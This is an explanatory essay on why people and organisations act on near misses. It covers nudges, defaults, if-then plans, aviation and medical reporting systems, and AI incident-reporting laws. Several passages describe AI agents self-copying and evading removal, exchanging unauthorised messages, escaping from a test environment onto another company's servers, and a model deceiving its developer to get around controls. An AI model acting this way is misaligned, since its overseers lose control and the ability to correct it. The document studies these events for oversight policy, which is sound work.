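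A binding limit on every major competitor, with reliable inspections, would test the incentives explanation. Executives who had carried on only because of their rivals should welcome it. If they opposed it even after China had accepted the same terms, competition was probably not their main reason, although they might still sincerely believe the danger is small. The White House accord can't serve as this test because it is voluntary.

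Drift would show up in a company's records. An outside investigator could take one kind of serious alert, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, and count how often staff stopped work in response. If they stopped nine times in ten during the first year but three times in ten during the third, even though the alerts were just as serious and reliable, the company would have drifted. The investigator would also need the same records from companies that never had a major incident.

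People who think the risk is small could help by saying in advance what would change their minds. An official might write down that she would support a pause if an agent copied itself to outside computers and evaded removal for a week. If that happened and she supported a pause, her earlier opposition would look like honest disagreement. If she instead decided that a week was too short to justify a pause, she would have to explain what she had learned since she chose it.

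## What makes people and organisations act on a near miss?

An official who writes down in advance what would change her mind will find it harder to explain away the next incident, but only if she is willing to be persuaded. Other people may already accept the warning and need a practical obstacle removed. A man who believes his friend's story may need a cheaper electrician, and a caretaker who replaces the socket without telling anyone may need a reporting form that takes two minutes.

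The best studies of these remedies measure what people do. Others record what people say they would do, or how they judge an imagined case. Some remedies are supported only by expert advice.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting costs too much or is too much trouble | Make it cheaper, easier or the default | Measured behaviour, though publication bias exaggerates the effects |
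| People mean to act but never do | If-then plans | Measured behaviour, mostly for other kinds of goal |
| The story sounds like a harmless escape | Say how close it came and who else is exposed | Stated intentions |
| Staff mistake near misses for successes | Leaders who stress safety | Measured reporting, without random assignment |
| Staff fear punishment | Confidential reporting | Measured reporting in aviation, stated intentions in medicine |
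| Nobody has to act on a report | A duty to respond | Expert recommendation, with precedents from nuclear power |

### Making the remedy cheaper or easier

A lower price can change the right decision. If the homeowner knows that 29 similar homes had no trouble, rewiring would avoid an expected loss of about $4,170, so a discount of more than $830 would make the rewiring worth buying. A discount might also make him more likely to believe his friend. In the earlier model of convenient beliefs, he dismisses her story when rewiring costs $6,000 but accepts it at $5,500. Nobody seems to have tested this effect on belief with a real warning.

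Making it easier to act may also help. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compares ways of changing behaviour. Greater convenience had the largest average effect (1.18 standard deviations), but this figure comes from only three results, and the true average could be anywhere from slightly negative to very large. Making an option more accessible had a smaller but more certain effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

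A *default* is what people get if they do nothing. Making the safer option the default helps people who prefer to leave things alone, because they no longer have to act to get it. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and reported in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* that defaults shift decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. That could raise an option's share of choices from 50 percent to about 75 percent.

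The true effect is probably smaller. Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, which inflates averages like this one. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this in a large collection of studies of *nudges*, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

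After the correction, the structural effect could be anything from zero to 0.43, and it was 0.23 when the researchers used only the most precise result from each study. In *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) analysed the same data differently and also found signs of substantial publication bias. The results stopped abruptly at or just below zero, as they would if unfavourable ones had gone unpublished.

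Complete records from governments avoid much of this problem. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two organisations that test nudges for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, these nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges reported in academic journals.

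Even an increase of 1.4 points can be worthwhile. If a city spent $1,000 on letters to 1,000 homeowners, and the letters led 14 more of them to arrange an inspection worth $340 more than its price, the benefit would be $4,760.

Defaults may work best when people decide quickly. White and colleagues (2021) note in *The Limits of Defaults* that many studies found making an action the default had no benefit or backfired. In their own experiments, defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. Few people agree to a $5,000 rewiring job in a hurry, so a default probably wouldn't settle the homeowner's decision.

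The homeowner might get an inspection if his friend arranged it for him. When her electrician comes back to finish her repairs, she could ask the electrician to look at both houses that day, and tell the homeowner that the electrician will come on Thursday unless he cancels. The homeowner would not have to find anyone or compare quotes, and he could still say no.

### Deciding in advance what would count

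An inspection is useful only if he acts on the result. With a 35 percent chance of finding the fault, it is worth up to about $540 to him if he would rewire after a bad report. If he would rewire only one time in three, it is worth about $180, which is less than its $200 cost. The inspection is worth paying for only if there is at least a 37 percent chance that he would act on a bad report.

*If-then plans*, which psychologists call implementation intentions, are meant to help people do what they intend to do. The person names a situation and what he will do when it arises, such as "If it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will go for a run." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which such plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. By 2024 there were 642 tests, with average effects ranging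 from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Publication bias may have inflated these figures too.

The plans worked better when people rehearsed them and were highly motivated. So they should help the man who means to call an electrician but never does, and do little for a man who thinks his friend is exaggerating.

The homeowner could write two plans before the electrician arrives:

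- If the electrician finds the fault that my friend had, then I will accept a quote of up to $6,500 that afternoon.
- If a second socket smoulders this year in one of the 30 homes I know, then I will have the house rewired.

Both follow from the decision rule, because a confirmed fault makes rewiring worth about $6,540 and a second near miss among the 30 homes makes it worth about $5,360. Writing the numbers down before he sees the quote also protects him from deciding afterwards that the fault isn't very serious.

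That protection goes beyond what the studies tested. They mostly used an obvious cue, such as a time or place, and measured whether people did what they had planned. A fault like a friend's is a less obvious cue, and a reluctant homeowner can argue that his own isn't really the same. He should choose a trigger that somebody else can check, and perhaps give his friend a copy of the plan.

### What should the friend tell him?

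AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article from a professional association for workplace health, warns that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. "I had a scare with a socket, but it's fine now" is easy to take that way. A more useful report of a near miss would cover three things.

She should say how close the socket came to starting a fire. She may not know how easily that could have happened, but she can ask her electrician and pass on his estimate, which could determine whether rewiring is worth the money.

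She should also explain what stopped the fire. If a circuit breaker cut the current, the homeowner should check that he has one. If the burning socket went out by itself, an inch from dry timber while everyone was asleep, then the house had no protection and his doesn't either.

Finally, she should say what the two houses have in common, such as the age of the wiring, the make of the sockets or the firm that installed them. If the same builder wired both houses in the same year, her friend has much less reason to think his wiring is different. She should also mention how many years her wiring gave no trouble, even though this makes her story less alarming.

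The hurricane experiments support the first two suggestions, because people who heard how a near miss could have ended badly were more willing to take precautions. But those participants mostly said what they would do in an imaginary storm. No study seems to have trained people to report near misses this way and then checked whether their friends spent any money on precautions.

### Getting staff to recognise a near miss

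People in an organisation can't pass on a near miss if they all regard it as a success. Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, studied when NASA staff distinguish near misses from successes. They used a database of anomalies on unmanned missions. The database covered flights from 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

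NASA staff reported more near misses when their leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency (a stronger *safety climate*), and when the project had higher stakes. Each condition made a difference on its own, and the effect of each depended on the other. In later laboratory experiments, both conditions made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

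The NASA records show what people did at work, which is better evidence than a questionnaire. But NASA didn't assign periods of strong and weak safety climate at random. Leaders often talk most about safety after a disaster, when staff might report more anyway because they are frightened or because investigators are reading the files. The experiments help with this, although judging a case in a laboratory is easier than telling your manager that their successful mission nearly failed.

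The study also doesn't show that better reporting led to fewer failures, but the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* is a reason to think it might have. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003 because foam debris had struck it during launch. Foam debris had also struck shuttles during at least seven earlier launches. According to BYU News, *Columbia* flew during a period when NASA staff reported few near misses.

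Managers may be able to improve recognition of near misses with little effort. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Subtle messages about accountability, the importance of the project or avoiding risk made participants examine near misses more critically. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many other findings about subtle messages, so this one needs an independent test. Madsen, a co-author of the NASA study, told BYU News that leaders also have to back up what they say, because employees can tell what managers really value.

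He gave airlines more specific advice, telling Newswise that staff should look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they happen so often. A NASA manager who searched the shuttle's records for such events in 1985 would have found the damage to the O-rings.

### How pilots report near misses

Staff who recognise a near miss may still keep quiet, especially if they caused it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with this by separating the people who collect reports from those who can punish the person reporting.

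A pilot who strays from his assigned altitude, for example, can send a written account to NASA. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report too. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can't revoke anyone's licence. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

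If the agency finds out about the mistake another way, the pilot can still avoid a penalty by showing that he filed a report within ten days, as long as the breach was accidental. NASA's analysts read the reports for signs of a hazard and alert the agency and the industry, but they can't order either to act.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls this system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. People have filed more than two million reports since it began in 1975, and some describe hazards that no other source revealed. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to its protections, NASA's independence and the agency's decision to involve the industry in the design from the start.

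The number of reports can rise even when flying is becoming safer. Suppose pilots report 20 percent of 100 near misses one year and 40 percent of 80 the next. Reports would rise from 20 to 32. An airline that rewarded managers for a falling count would reward some of them because their pilots reported a smaller share of near misses.

Counts of AI incidents have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases, relies on news reports. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it therefore contains too many attention-grabbing events and probably too few dull ones.

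The aviation model has also been hard to copy. American railways have a confidential system, again run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener. The companies compete fiercely and share little about how they build their models. Unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but AI companies' staff have almost no unions.

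### Does reporting reduce harm?

Some of the best evidence comes from computer security. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on American states that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft in those states fell by an average of 10.1 percent. Some states excused companies from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

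These figures measure harm, or at least complaints about it, but they concern breaches that had already happened. The companies may also have improved their security because they feared the attorney general, a fear that a confidential system for reporting near misses is designed to prevent.

Hospitals have many near misses to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. But it is unclear how much reporting near misses helps patients. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of health-care reporting systems in 2015. They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients did better as a result.

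Reporting may still be useful in medicine. Serious harm is rare enough that a single hospital would struggle to detect an improvement, and better reporting can make a hospital's own statistics look worse. But hospitals have collected reports for decades, so a large benefit should probably have been easier to find. Many staff fix a problem and never mention it, and those who do file a report may find that nobody has the time or authority to act on it.

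Protection from punishment might bring in more reports. In a survey of health-care providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report for a court case. But a busy doctor may not act on that intention.

Advice on designing near-miss reporting systems is plentiful but mostly untested. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, recommends anonymity, a blame-free environment and short forms. CNA calls these "promising practices" because it had not checked them against data.

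### What must AI companies report?

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026) concluded that no binding AI rules require companies to report near misses in general. A few do require reports of particular events in which nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Does it cover events without harm? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
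|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only some breaches of fundamental rights | National authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| EU code of practice, most advanced general-purpose models | Also serious cybersecurity breaches, such as stolen model weights | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| California's SB 53 | Only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
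| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 requires the theft of a model's weights to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know within hours that the weights have been stolen but never find out what the thief did with them.

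By December 2026, only some of these rules applied. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. Its requirements for general-purpose models already applied, but the code of practice explaining how to meet them was voluntary.

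New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have covered events such as a model acting on its own or its weights escaping, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Before the law was final, the state replaced much of that text with language based on California's law.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why these definitions matter. It injured nobody, so in California it would have to qualify as deception. The agents exchanged messages that OpenAI hadn't authorised, but a lawyer could argue that they were trying to pass a test and weren't deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't show the materially greater risk of catastrophe that the law also requires.

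### Where should the line be?

A broad definition of a near miss captures more of them but can make the important ones harder to find. Suppose a government agency can investigate 100 reports a year. If companies must report every unauthorised action by an AI agent, the agency might receive 5,000 reports, of which 20 reveal a serious flaw. If it investigated 100 at random, it would find less than one of the 20 on average. If a narrower rule produced 200 reports, including 15 of those 20, it would find seven or eight on average by investigating 100 at random.

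The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard broadly, as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or major disruption. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that staff would struggle to apply this definition in a hurry. An engineer who sees at two in the morning that a model is being used against a water plant may be unable to judge what harm is plausible.

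Ortega would require developers to write a *national security case* before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, if the case claimed that the model couldn't help an amateur attack a power grid, and an amateur then used it to plan such an attack, the developer would have to report this even if the plan caused no outage.

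Nuclear power works in much the same way. In 2024 an American plant notified the regulator because one of its defences, a building designed to contain radioactive leaks, had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

Ortega acknowledges that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, which is a bigger gap. The model at the centre of the July attack was internal, so the proposal would not have covered it.

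Gomez and colleagues instead list three events that should trigger an international response at once, even if no one has been hurt: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. Other near misses would lead to a lower-level alert if they revealed a flaw that could affect other systems or countries.

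They tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five met the criteria for a full response, two met those for an alert, and three met neither set. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to reach a database containing 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but criminals could have used the same route. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin met neither set of criteria, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

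This was a useful check, but the researchers judged the cases themselves and acknowledge that others might have judged them differently. The criteria also allow several minor incidents with a shared cause to count as one serious incident, which California's SB 53 does not. A company whose agents had 80 minor escapes would therefore have more to explain under these criteria than under SB 53.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, which depend partly on where a problem appears. Level 1 means signs of trouble have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. But the July attack began in a test and ended on another company's servers, so a test environment is reassuring only if the model can't get out of it.

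### Who has to do something about it?

A report can reach the right office in time without leading to any action. NASA's analysts noticed the danger of flying behind Boeing 757s, but nobody acted on it until after several accidents.

California's rules have the same weakness. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports about AI but can't order a developer to change its safeguards. The EU goes further for high-risk systems. Once its postponed rules apply, a national authority will have to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident, and the company will have to investigate and correct the problem. But that deadline won't apply to a near miss that doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident.

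Ortega would give a government agency the power to examine the model, find the cause of an incident, and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness. The last power matters because a near miss at one company may be the only warning its rivals get. American nuclear regulators already have such powers. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which damaged safety systems but released no radiation, they began a research programme that led to new fire rules for all plants in 1980. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

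Powers like these can discourage people from speaking up. Wei and Heim point out that a system for learning from mistakes usually needs to protect the people who report them, while a system for holding companies responsible needs the power to punish them. They suggest running the two separately. Companies could have a legal duty to report a short list of serious events to a regulator, while their employees could report anything else in confidence to a body that can't punish anyone. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, helps explain why employees might want that protection.

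Planning the response in advance would help too. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments prepare emergency procedures. Such procedures are if-then plans for institutions, although the studies of if-then plans tested individuals.

The housing company with 400 flats could adopt such a rule now. If a socket smoulders in any flat, an electrician inspects 20 others within a week, and a manager who wants to skip the inspection must give the tenants written reasons. At $200 a flat, the inspections would cost $4,000. If one flat in ten has the fault, they would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one more, and the caretaker wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the first fault mattered.

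OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts works in a similar way. But OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. By December 2026, no law in California or New York required a developer to stop after a near miss, or gave anyone outside the company the power to decide when it could start again.
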